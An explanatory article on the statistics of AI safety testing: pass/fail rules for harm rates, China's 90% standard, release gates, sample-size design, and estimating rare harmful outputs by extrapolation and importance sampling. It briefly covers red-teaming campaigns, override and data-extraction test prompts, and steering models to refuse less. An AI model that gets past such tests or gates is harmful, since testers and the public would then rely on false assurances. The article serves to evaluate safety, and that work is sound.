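Equivalence testing builds in this requirement. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. A small trial has a wide interval, so it can't support the claim. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which tests a model that chooses among options, uses this logic for quantities that should stay within a band, and the model passes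 only if the interval lies inside that band.

The demonstration rule resembles a one-sided equivalence test, with a fixed limit in place of the margin. If the new model is instead compared with another model, the corresponding method is a non-inferiority test, which must show that any increase in harm rate is smaller than the margin. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends quantifying such margins when a developer claims that a system is at least as safe as a comparator.

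Suppose the old and new models each produce 5 harmful outputs in 500. The measured difference is zero, but by the normal approximation the new model's rate could be about 1 percentage point higher than the old model's, or roughly double. If the margin for an acceptable increase is half a percentage point, the developer has not shown that the new model is as safe as the old one.

Another fix keeps the non-rejection rule but requires a minimum power. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) does this for AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. After an update, an agent passes the regression check if the test finds no significant decline and had enough power to detect a decline of a chosen size. Without that power, the verdict is inconclusive. This stops developers from passing by running a tiny test, but declines smaller than the chosen size can still go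 undetected and add up over a series of updates.

### A national standard: China's 90% rule

China applies a point-estimate rule to generative AI services for the public. The rule is in GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Clause 5.2, as translated by Georgetown University's CSET, requires that at least 90% of a model's outputs be free of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert state power, gender discrimination, privacy violations and infringement of intellectual property.

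Clause B.2.2.2, in an appendix of reference methods, describes the test. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions and cover all 31 risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of these at random and check the outputs by hand. They also draw at least 1,000 at random for a technical check with tools such as keyword lists and classifiers. In each check, at least 90% of the outputs must be free of the listed risks. Assessors compare the measured shares directly with 90%, without a confidence bound, and the only verdicts are compliant and non-compliant.

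With 1,000 questions, a service passes a check if at most 100 outputs contain a listed risk. The table shows how often that happens. Its last column assumes that the two checks use independent draws and that neither mislabels an output. If the draws overlap, the chance of passing both is between the values in the two columns.

| True share of risky outputs | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both checks |
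|---|---|---|
| 9% | 88% | 77% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 11% | 17% | 3% |
| 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A service that produces risky outputs 9% of the time meets the standard but fails a single check about one time in eight. A service at 11% doesn't meet the standard but passes about one time in six. The demonstration rule would lower the cut-off for one check from 100 risky outputs to 84, and the service at 9% would then pass only 27% of the time. The non-rejection rule would raise the cut-off to 116.

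Sampling error is a modest problem here because 1,000 questions is a large sample for a limit as high as 10%. If a service barely passes, with 100 risky outputs, the upper bound on its rate is 11.7%. A regulator who would tolerate 11% but not 12% could be content with this gate. Whether 10% is a suitable limit is a separate question. The test questions target the listed risks, so the measured share doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use.

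The standard also tests refusals. Assessors draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set. It must also refuse at most 5% of the second, so a service can't comply by refusing everything. The sampling error is proportionally larger in these tests than in the 1,000-question check. A model that refuses 6% of the questions it should answer is a fifth above the limit and passes 28% of the time. A service that is also a fifth above the limit in the 1,000-question check, at 12%, passes 3% of the time.

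### A software release gate with a 95% safety pass rate

Software teams use the same rule with much smaller tests. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant built from several language-model agents. Before each internal release, the assistant had to pass at least 95% of its safety tests, which included attempts to override its instructions and to extract personal data. The gate also had thresholds for four other measures, such as response time and the share of answers with sources.

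Over four weeks, the team ran the gate 38 times, with suites of 13 to 133 tests. The safety pass rate was between 96% and 100% every time, so the safety limit never blocked a release. The gate rejected two builds, both for missing sources.

These results are weak evidence that the safety failure rate was below 5%. Only some of the tests in each suite concerned safety, but even if all of them had, none of the 38 runs would have passed under the demonstration rule. In the largest suite, which had 133 tests, a pass rate of 97% would mean four failures, which gives an upper bound of 6.7%. The two runs with 13 tests each had no failures, which gives an upper bound of 20.6% for each run.

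Maiorano describes the 95% limit as near-zero tolerance for failures of the safety filters. A lenient gate is defensible for a system in internal testing, since a bad build reaches only colleagues and the team can withdraw it. The same gate would offer little protection before a public launch. Maiorano suggests raising the limit to 99% for healthcare, but even the largest suite, with 133 tests, is less than half the size of the running gate and too small to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

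### Who should carry the burden of proof

The main argument for putting the burden on the developer is that other people suffer most of the harm from a false pass. The developer also knows the model best and can usually afford a larger test. Under the non-rejection rule, however, a developer benefits from testing less. Medicine adopted a similar burden after disasters including thalidomide. Kaur recalls that early drug approvals had treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and these failures led regulators to require trials with adequate power.

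The opposing argument is that holding back a safe model also has a downside. Feng and colleagues count the "unnecessary withholding of safe and useful models" as the second error that a certification procedure can make, and want testers to quantify it as well. In the example with 500 prompts, the demonstration rule holds back a model whose harm rate is half the limit 71% of the time. If that model would have replaced an older one with a harm rate of 2%, users keep a product with four times the harm rate while they wait.

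Medicine has an example of this error too. Altman and Bland describe trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, for heart attacks. Only 5 of 24 trials found a statistically significant effect, but the 24 together showed a 22% reduction in mortality. The individual trials were too small to demonstrate this benefit, so doctors were slow to recognise the drugs' value, and patients went without an effective treatment in the meantime.

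Altman and Bland place the burden of proof on different sides in different cases. They consider it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence in its favour. For possible threats to public health, such as pesticide residues in drinking water, they question whether a lack of evidence justifies doing nothing. In both cases they are reluctant to expose people to something when evidence is lacking. This reasoning favours the demonstration rule for a new AI release and counts against leaving a model on the market merely because nobody has proved that its harm rate is too high.

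The streptokinase trials were too small, and pooling them settled the question without a lower standard of proof, so the case supports the non-rejection rule less than it first seems to. AI developers can often enlarge a test far more cheaply than doctors can recruit patients. The earlier plan with 3,000 prompts usually passes a model whose harm rate is half the limit but rarely passes one at the limit. When developers can afford such a test, it is a better way to reduce the harm of withholding acceptable models than a weaker rule.

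For very rare harms, a large enough test may not be feasible, and then the demonstration rule can block every model, safe or not. Kaur concludes that decisions in such cases must rest on other kinds of evidence. The non-rejection rule doesn't solve this problem, because it would clear nearly every model on little evidence. It works better as an alarm for a model that has already passed a stricter test, when a needless shutdown would be disruptive and data from real use keep accumulating.

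The point-estimate rule makes sense if both errors are about equally bad and the test is large. It is easy to explain and check, which matters for a standard that many companies must apply. A regulator can compensate for the rule's leniency by setting the limit below the unacceptable rate, provided the standard also sets a minimum sample size.

### Inconclusive results

Three harmful outputs in 500 show neither that the rate is below 1% nor that it is above. Under a three-outcome rule, the model passes if the upper confidence bound is below the limit, fails if the lower bound is above it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive verdict. With 500 prompts and a 1% limit, zero or one harmful output is a pass, two to nine are inconclusive, and ten or more are a fail. A model with a true harm rate of 0.5% gets an inconclusive verdict 71% of the time, compared with 93% for a model at 1% and 7% for a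 model at 3%.

İşcan fixed a rule of this type before testing the sensor software, so that a small number of releases would not automatically count as success or failure. The software needed at least 59 releases without an error to support the claim that its error rate was within 5%. Even with no errors, the releases had to come from at least two-thirds of the 24 physical systems in the benchmark, and no system could contribute more than 20% of them. Otherwise the verdict would have been inconclusive despite a low upper bound on the error rate.

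Bhardwaj gives an example of how more data can resolve an inconclusive verdict. An agent must succeed in at least 85% of trials, and its measured success rate is 90%. After 50 trials, the 95% interval starts at about 79%, below the required 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the measured rate stays at 90%, the verdict is still inconclusive after 100 trials but becomes a pass after 200.

Bhardwaj uses both ends of a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter than using two one-sided 95% bounds. With exact intervals, 500 prompts and a 1% limit, the stricter rule would make one harmful output inconclusive instead of a pass, and ten inconclusive instead of a fail. *Rigel-Ladon* requires the whole interval to be on the safe side for a pass, but only the measured value to be on the wrong side for a fail. This leaves fewer results undecided but produces more false fails.

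The middle verdict in Maiorano's gate, hold, instead means that the measured rate narrowly missed its limit, regardless of the number of tests. A build goes on hold if a measure misses its limit but reaches at least 70% of it, which for safety means a pass rate from 66.5% to just under 95%. A build with 13 safety tests and no failures would be promoted, although the evidence about its failure rate is very thin. No build went on hold in the 38 runs.

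An inconclusive verdict must not count as a pass. *Operational Identity* (2026), which proposes an audit of whether software follows its declared rules for treating records as the same, says so explicitly. Auditors often can't reach a verdict because of privacy, security or trade secrets. If they reported these cases together with passes, a system that nobody could examine would look like one that had met the standard. A developer could then benefit from restricting the auditors' access, just as one can benefit from a small test under the non-rejection rule.

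An "inconclusive" verdict postpones the choice about the burden of proof but doesn't remove it, because someone must still decide whether to release the model. If models with inconclusive results are released, the gate works as a non-rejection rule, and if they are withheld, it works as a demonstration rule. The tester should decide before the test how to treat an inconclusive result, because afterwards the developer has a strong interest in reading it favourably.

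One option is more testing, under a plan that accounts for the extra look at the data. Another is human review, which Bhardwaj prefers to automatic blocking because teams may reasonably accept some uncertain results under supervision. The protection this gives depends on the reviewers and how many cases they get. For routine software updates, Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 trials per scenario. Under the threshold rule in the example above, an agent would then have to succeed in all 30 to pass. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would do so only 21% of the time, so most agents this good would go to review. Reviewers who see mostly good agents may start to approve them by habit, which would make the gate more like a non-rejection rule.

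A developer can also make a weaker claim that the data support. Besides the 5% limit, İşcan set a 10% limit in advance for an explicitly labelled assist tier. If the software had made 40 releases without an error, the upper bound would have been 7.2%, which passes the 10% limit but is inconclusive for the 5% limit. An AI developer could similarly offer a model to a small group of supervised users while collecting evidence for a general release, if it set that group's limit in advance.

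## How many test cases a gate needs

The running gate fails a model with a harm rate of 0.2% about 45% of the time. A larger test can reduce these false fails without letting more unsafe models through. The tester can calculate the required size in advance from four numbers: the limit, the highest acceptable chance of passing a model exactly at the limit, a safe rate (one so low that a model at that rate should nearly always pass), and the highest acceptable chance of failing a model at the safe rate.

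### Choosing n and c

As in factory inspection, an (n, c) plan tests n prompts and allows at most c harmful outputs. Write p_L for the limit, p_S for the safe rate and α for the acceptable chance of a false fail, and keep the false-pass risk at 5%. The plan must then satisfy two inequalities:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}\le 0.05$$

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}\,p_S^{\,i}(1-p_S)^{n-i}\ge 1-\alpha$$

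The first sum is the probability that a model passes when its harm rate is at the limit, and the second is the same probability at the safe rate. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes the same conditions as a pair of equations and notes that they have no simple, direct solution, so a computer has to search for one. The search starts with c = 0 and finds the smallest n that satisfies the first inequality. If that plan fails the second inequality, the computer raises c by one and tries again.

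For a 1% limit, the search goes through these plans:

| Harmful outputs allowed (c) | Prompts (n) | Highest measured rate that passes | False fails at a true rate of 0.1% | False fails at 0.2% | False fails at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 26% | 45% | 78% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 8% | 24% | 68% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 3% | 13% | 61% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |
| 4 | 913 | 0.44% | 0.2% | 4% | 48% |

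If the safe rate is 0.2% and the tester accepts a 10% chance of a false fail, the test needs 773 prompts, with three harmful outputs allowed. If the tester accepts only a 5% chance, the test needs 913 prompts, with four allowed. All five plans have at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose harm rate is at the limit. The larger plans fail safe models less often because the highest measured rate that passes moves closer to the limit as the test grows.

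Test sizes between these steps waste prompts. With 472 prompts, a single harmful output still fails the model, so a safe model with a 0.2% harm rate passes only 39% of the time, compared with 55% for 299 prompts. The 173 extra prompts cut the chance of a false pass to 0.9%, which is stricter than the tester asked for. The tester also has to fix n and c before seeing any results, because a plan that can stop early or add prompts later needs different cut-offs.

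### Acceptance sampling in factories

This way of designing a test comes from the American telephone industry. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, set out to protect buyers from defective lots at the lowest inspection cost. Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) dates the concept of the consumer's risk to 1924 and reports extensive use since then. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* puts the first application too late, in the US military's testing of bullets during the Second World War, when testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

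Their worked example uses 1,000-piece lots, a limit of 3% defective and a 10% risk of accepting a lot at that limit. The factory normally produces 0.45% defective pieces. Inspectors reject 28.7% of these good lots if they check 75 pieces and allow no defects, but 4.2% if they check 170 and allow two.

Dodge and Romig chose between such plans by the average number of inspections per lot. Inspectors had to check every remaining piece of a lot that failed, so a smaller sample could lead to more inspections overall. The 75-piece plan required 340 inspections per lot on average, the 170-piece plan 205, and a 325-piece plan, which almost never failed a good lot, 325. The 170-piece plan required the fewest of those they compared.

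An AI developer can't check every output a model will ever produce and replace the harmful ones, so a false fail leads to delay and needless retraining instead. The developer can put a price on that and choose the test plan with the lowest expected total cost. Suppose the safe rate is 0.2% and a false fail costs as much as 5,000 test prompts. The expected total cost, in prompts, is the number of prompts in the test plus 5,000 times the chance of a false fail. It is 2,551 for the plan with 299 prompts, 1,130 for 773 and 1,104 for 913. It rises to 1,150 for the next plan, which has 1,049 prompts and allows five harmful outputs, so the best choice is 913.

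Dodge and Romig stress that inspectors use the number of defects to decide what to do with a lot, not to estimate its quality. The same applies to the gate. A model that passes with four harmful outputs in 913 has met the 1% limit, but the developer has no grounds for advertising a harm rate of 0.44%.

### What happens when the limit falls

The tables that Dodge and Romig published cover limits from 0.5% to 10%. Some AI gates are in this range. For the 10% limit set by the Standardization Administration of China, 29 outputs without a listed risk would be enough under the demonstration rule. For severe harms, however, a developer may want a much lower limit, and the smallest possible test grows in proportion:

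| Limit | Prompts needed if no output is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

These are the minimum sizes, at which a single harmful output fails the model. A plan that allows four harmful outputs needs about three times as many prompts at every limit. If a person takes a minute to label each output, 299 outputs take about five hours and 299,572 take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Even at the lowest limit in the table, 0.001%, a model that gives a million answers a day produces ten harmful ones.

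The top grade in the MLCommons benchmark requires a rate below 0.1%. The benchmark has enough prompts to test that limit overall, but not within a single hazard category. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0, describes an official set of 12,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories. A model could produce up to six harmful outputs across all 12,000 prompts and still demonstrate a rate below 0.1%. In a single category, even 1,000 harmless outputs give an upper bound of 0.30%, three times the limit.

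Harm rates this low do occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly gave the same harmful queries to five safety-tuned models, harmful answers could be so rare that they appeared only with thousands of samples. The paper also presents a method that needs fewer samples.

### The older argument from life-critical software

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability required of systems such as flight controls. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one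 failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Demonstrating that failure rate by the rule of three would take even longer, because it requires 30 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in real use. If each test input takes a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs per second in real use, but 1.3 years for one that receives one input a day. They consider this exception irrelevant to flight controls, which can't be slowed down.

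A harm-rate limit for a language model usually applies to each output rather than each hour of operation, and a developer can run many copies of the model at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below one in 100,000 takes 299,572 outputs, none of them harmful, which a developer can generate in 50 minutes at 100 outputs per second. A limit of one in a billion would take nearly a year at the same speed. Generating outputs is therefore not the main obstacle at the limits AI developers have published. Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. Labelling outputs as harmful or harmless likewise costs more than generating them, and automating it introduces errors that matter more as the limit falls. The tester also needs hundreds of thousands of prompts that aren't just variations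 on one another.

Developers can't avoid the need for large test sets by extrapolating from a record of fixes. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing bugs one at a time cut the failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08% over six recorded stages. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the flight-control requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. An AI developer who retrains a model after each failure faces a similar difficulty, because however good the trend looks, only tests of the final version can confirm that it continued.

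The second shortcut is to multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, and a filter misses 0.1% of the harmful answers in a standard test set. If the two failures are unrelated, a harmful answer reaches a user once in a million prompts. Showing that both rates are below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases for each, but showing directly that the combined rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million. The shortcut works only if the failures are unrelated. If the filter tends to miss the harmful answers this model produces, the combined rate could be close to 0.1%.

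Butler and Finelli made this objection to systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Their argument has influenced engineering practice but hasn't ended statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at the strictest safety level. It also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

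### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur treats the limits of testing as a question about belief. Suppose a model is either unsafe, with harm rate p_u, or safe, with a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the test result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is safe. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after the test. The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift these odds within a given testing budget. In the direction of safety, the most favourable result is a clean one, with no harmful output in n prompts. Its likelihood ratio is

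$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^{n}$$

A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. For 520 prompts, an unsafe rate of 0.1% and a safe rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A perfect result should therefore lower a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to only 44%. Rescoring or summarising the same outputs later cannot provide more evidence.

Kaur's rule for weighing the two errors determines how small the ratio must be. If an unsafe release is L times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O₀ before the test, the likelihood ratio must be at most

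$$\tau=\frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

Setting the ratio for a clean result equal to this threshold gives the number of clean prompts needed:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

In the earlier example, the regulator has L = 100 and even odds, so τ is 0.01 and the regulator needs 915 clean prompts for an unsafe rate of 1% and a safe rate of 0.5%. A regulator who starts out 90% confident that the model is safe needs 478, and one who starts out 90% confident that it is unsafe needs 1,351. The harm rate affects the number of prompts far more than starting beliefs do. Kaur calculates that a regulator starting from even odds needs 9,204 clean prompts when the unsafe rate is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%, with the safe rate at half the unsafe rate each time.

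Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result can't even halve the odds that a model is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%. A developer with fast automated grading could run more, but this boundary is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so ten times as many would lower it only to about 0.00014%.

The calculation also shows when a clean result is strong evidence. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. At this rate, both results are evidence that the model is safe. An unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and a model at 0.5% about half as many, so the safer model is more likely to produce exactly one. The plan with 473 prompts and one harmful output allowed relies on the same reasoning.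 At an unsafe rate of 0.1%, a single harmful output is evidence that the model is unsafe, and it carries 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

Testers can also get more evidence from each trial by searching for harm more skilfully. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to produce harm, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses on a fixed benchmark where unsafe models produce harm on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05%. The whole campaign counts as one trial in this comparison, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. However often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, its failure is evidence of safety only if it succeeds less often against safe ones.

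### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 items needed for a clean result to meet the 1% limit. None has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit. A model with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% would produce a clean result 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

Like AdvBench, the other suites are weak at comparing two models. Their power to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% ranges from 14.9% to 59.3%, and reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts per model.

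The only figure this audit takes from each suite is its number of items. Kaur assumes the harm rates, so the results don't describe how any model behaves. Two of the suites don't measure how often a model can be led into harm. XSTest counts needless refusals of safe prompts, and SafetyBench is the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier. Their sizes still show what a suite of that length could establish about a harm rate. The table applies a 1% limit and a false-pass risk of at most 5% to the five suites whose sizes Kaur gives.

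| Suite | Items | Harmful outputs allowed | Chance that a 0.2% model passes | Chance that a 0.5% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | too small | 0% | 0% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0 | 53% | 21% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0 | 45% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 1 | 72% | 27% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 13 | over 99.9% | 83% |

Safe models are less likely to pass HarmBench than StrongREJECT, because HarmBench has more prompts on which they can fail, but its 400 prompts are still too few to allow one harmful output. Having at least 299 prompts is therefore a weak standard, since it makes it possible for a safe model to pass but not necessarily likely.

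### How much depends on the safe rate

Designing a gate and doing Kaur's calculation both require a safe rate, and the answer can change a lot depending on which rate is used. The next table keeps the limit and the unsafe rate at 1% and varies only the safe rate. The middle columns give the smallest gate that keeps both error risks at or below 5%. The last two columns give the number of clean prompts that would satisfy the regulator with a threshold of 0.01, and how often a model at the safe rate would get through that many cleanly.

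| Safe rate | Prompts for the gate | Harmful outputs allowed | Clean prompts for the regulator | Chance that a safe model produces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 628 | 2 | 509 | 60% |
| 0.2% | 913 | 4 | 573 | 32% |
| 0.5% | 3,137 | 22 | 915 | 1% |
| 0.8% | about 24,000 | about 215 | 2,282 | under 0.1% |

The gate grows so fast because n depends on the square of the gap between the two rates. If both error risks are 5%, a normal approximation gives

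$$n\approx\left(1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{p_L(1-p_L)}+\sqrt{p_S(1-p_S)}}{p_L-p_S}\right)^{2}$$

For a safe rate of 0.5% this comes to about 3,130, very close to the exact 3,137. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the test.

The last column shows a weakness in Kaur's more encouraging result. A clean run of 915 prompts would be convincing evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, but a model at 0.5% would achieve it only once in a hundred tests. The formula measures the strength of a clean result, but not how likely a safe model is to produce one. Allowing some harmful outputs makes a safe model more likely to pass but requires a larger test. Each harmful output adds about 139 prompts to the number the regulator needs. With 3,137 prompts, up to 16 harmful outputs would still meet the threshold, and a model at 0.5% would stay within that number about 60% of the time.

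A badly chosen safe rate also affects the two methods differently. In the gate, the 5% cap on false passes holds at the limit whatever the safe rate, so a poor choice makes the test needlessly large or fails too many good models. In Kaur's calculation, the safe rate affects the strength of the evidence. A developer who compares the unsafe rate with 0.1% instead of 0.5% can claim to have met the regulator's threshold after 509 clean prompts instead of 915. The regulator should therefore set the safe rate, or at least approve it before the test.

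Kaur's pessimistic result for rare harms depends less on the assumed safe rate. For an unsafe rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts is 0.77 if the safe rate is 0.05% and 0.59 if it is zero, so no choice of safe rate makes 520 clean prompts strong evidence. The safe rate does affect which harm rates are feasible to test. At an unsafe rate of 0.001%, halving the odds that the model is unsafe takes 138,629 clean prompts if the safe rate is half the unsafe rate, which exceeds Kaur's budget of 100,000, but only 69,315 if the safe rate is zero.

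## Estimating harm rates too low to observe directly

If a model's true harm rate is one in a million, a test with 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of finding nothing harmful. A billion queries would still produce about a thousand harmful outputs. ChatGPT alone handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Plain sampling needs about 3 million outputs, none of them harmful, to show that a rate is below one in a million, so researchers have looked for methods that get more information from each sample.

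A harm rate of one in a million can arise in two ways. Every prompt may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, or one prompt in 100,000 may have a 10% chance and the rest none. In the first case, the tester has to find answers that the model almost never gives. In the second, the dangerous prompts are probably missing from the test set.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

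*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses prompts missing from the test set. The method uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Two prompts can both receive harmless answers even if their elicitation probabilities are 0.1% and 0.00001%. The method uses such differences among 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 prompts.

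The tester first measures the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small values. The next step is to take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them:

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score of at least ψ, and a is negative because high scores are rare. The riskiest of n prompts should have roughly the score that one prompt in n reaches. Setting S to 1/n and converting back gives the forecast:

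$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷ (0.2%) for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ (1.7%) for 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that for many distributions, the distribution of the highest value in a large sample approaches one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form.

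A test of the method covered 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When the sample was 900 prompts and the set was 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

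In most of these tests, "harm" meant one fixed sentence, because the researchers could calculate its probability without sampling. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted those containing a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in that experiment were off by 17 percentage points on average.

A harm rate averages over all prompts, so it differs from the highest elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in n queries, by drawing simulated elicitation probabilities from the fitted line and the test data. Starting from 1,000 prompts, these forecasts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. A tester could estimate the harm rate by averaging the same simulated probabilities.

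The result is an estimate with no confidence bound. Because the line depends on ten prompts, another test set of the same size can give quite a different forecast. A tester can check the fit by forecasting from a random tenth of the prompts, comparing the forecast with the other nine tenths, and repeating with new random splits. This only tests forecasts up to the number of prompts the tester has. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes calculating worst-case risks for millions of queries from a few thousand, but the experiments on the riskiest prompt stopped at 90,000. The method also assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers adapt to the model.

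### Importance sampling

For answers that a model almost never gives, the standard tool is importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to language models by shifting a model's internal activations so that it refuses less. The estimate of the original model's harm probability is

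$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are outputs of the altered model, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the altered model, respectively, produce exactly the output x. Each is calculated by multiplying the model's probabilities for the successive words of x. Each output is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), so an output that the alteration made a thousand times as likely has a weight of 1/1000.

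Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to a prompt, A with a probability of 1 in a million and B with 9 in a million, so its harm probability is 0.001%. The altered model gives A 5% of the time and B 45% of the time. Both answers then have a weight of 0.00002. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.001%, which equals the true harm probability. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate, and plain sampling would need 100 million outputs to match that precision.

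The reduction in samples is far smaller on real models. For harmful requests to five models, *Estimating Tail Risks* reports estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples per prompt, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison excludes prompts whose plain samples contained nothing harmful, so its lowest reference rate is one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are much lower, down to 5 in a trillion for one prompt, and the comparison can't show whether those are right.

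The estimate for a single prompt is also a poor guide to a model's harm rate. When the researchers had another model reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without attempting an attack, the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% in the most harmful wording. A gate that covers many prompts should therefore draw a fresh prompt for each output, so that the same formula estimates the average harm rate across prompts.

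The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can. *Estimating Tail Risks* ensures this by blending some of the original model back in. But a gate relies on one test, and a single estimate can be far off if the altered model rarely produces some of those outputs. Suppose a different alteration gives A 50% of the time and B only 0.01%, so A now has a weight of 0.000002 and B a weight of 0.09. In 90% of tests with 1,000 outputs, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.0001%, ten times too low. In most of the rest, B appears once and the estimate is about nine times too high.

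Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right)$$

The first term depends only on r, the share of the altered model's outputs that are harmful. In the second term, χ² measures how much the altered model's mix of harmful outputs differs from the original model's. In the example, r is about one half under both alterations, but χ² rises from 0 to about 4,050 and the standard error rises from 3% of the true value to 285%. The tester would usually not notice, because when B never appears, every harmful output has the same weight and an effective sample size calculated from those weights looks perfect. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't use observed weights to confirm coverage of harmful outputs that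 nobody has observed.

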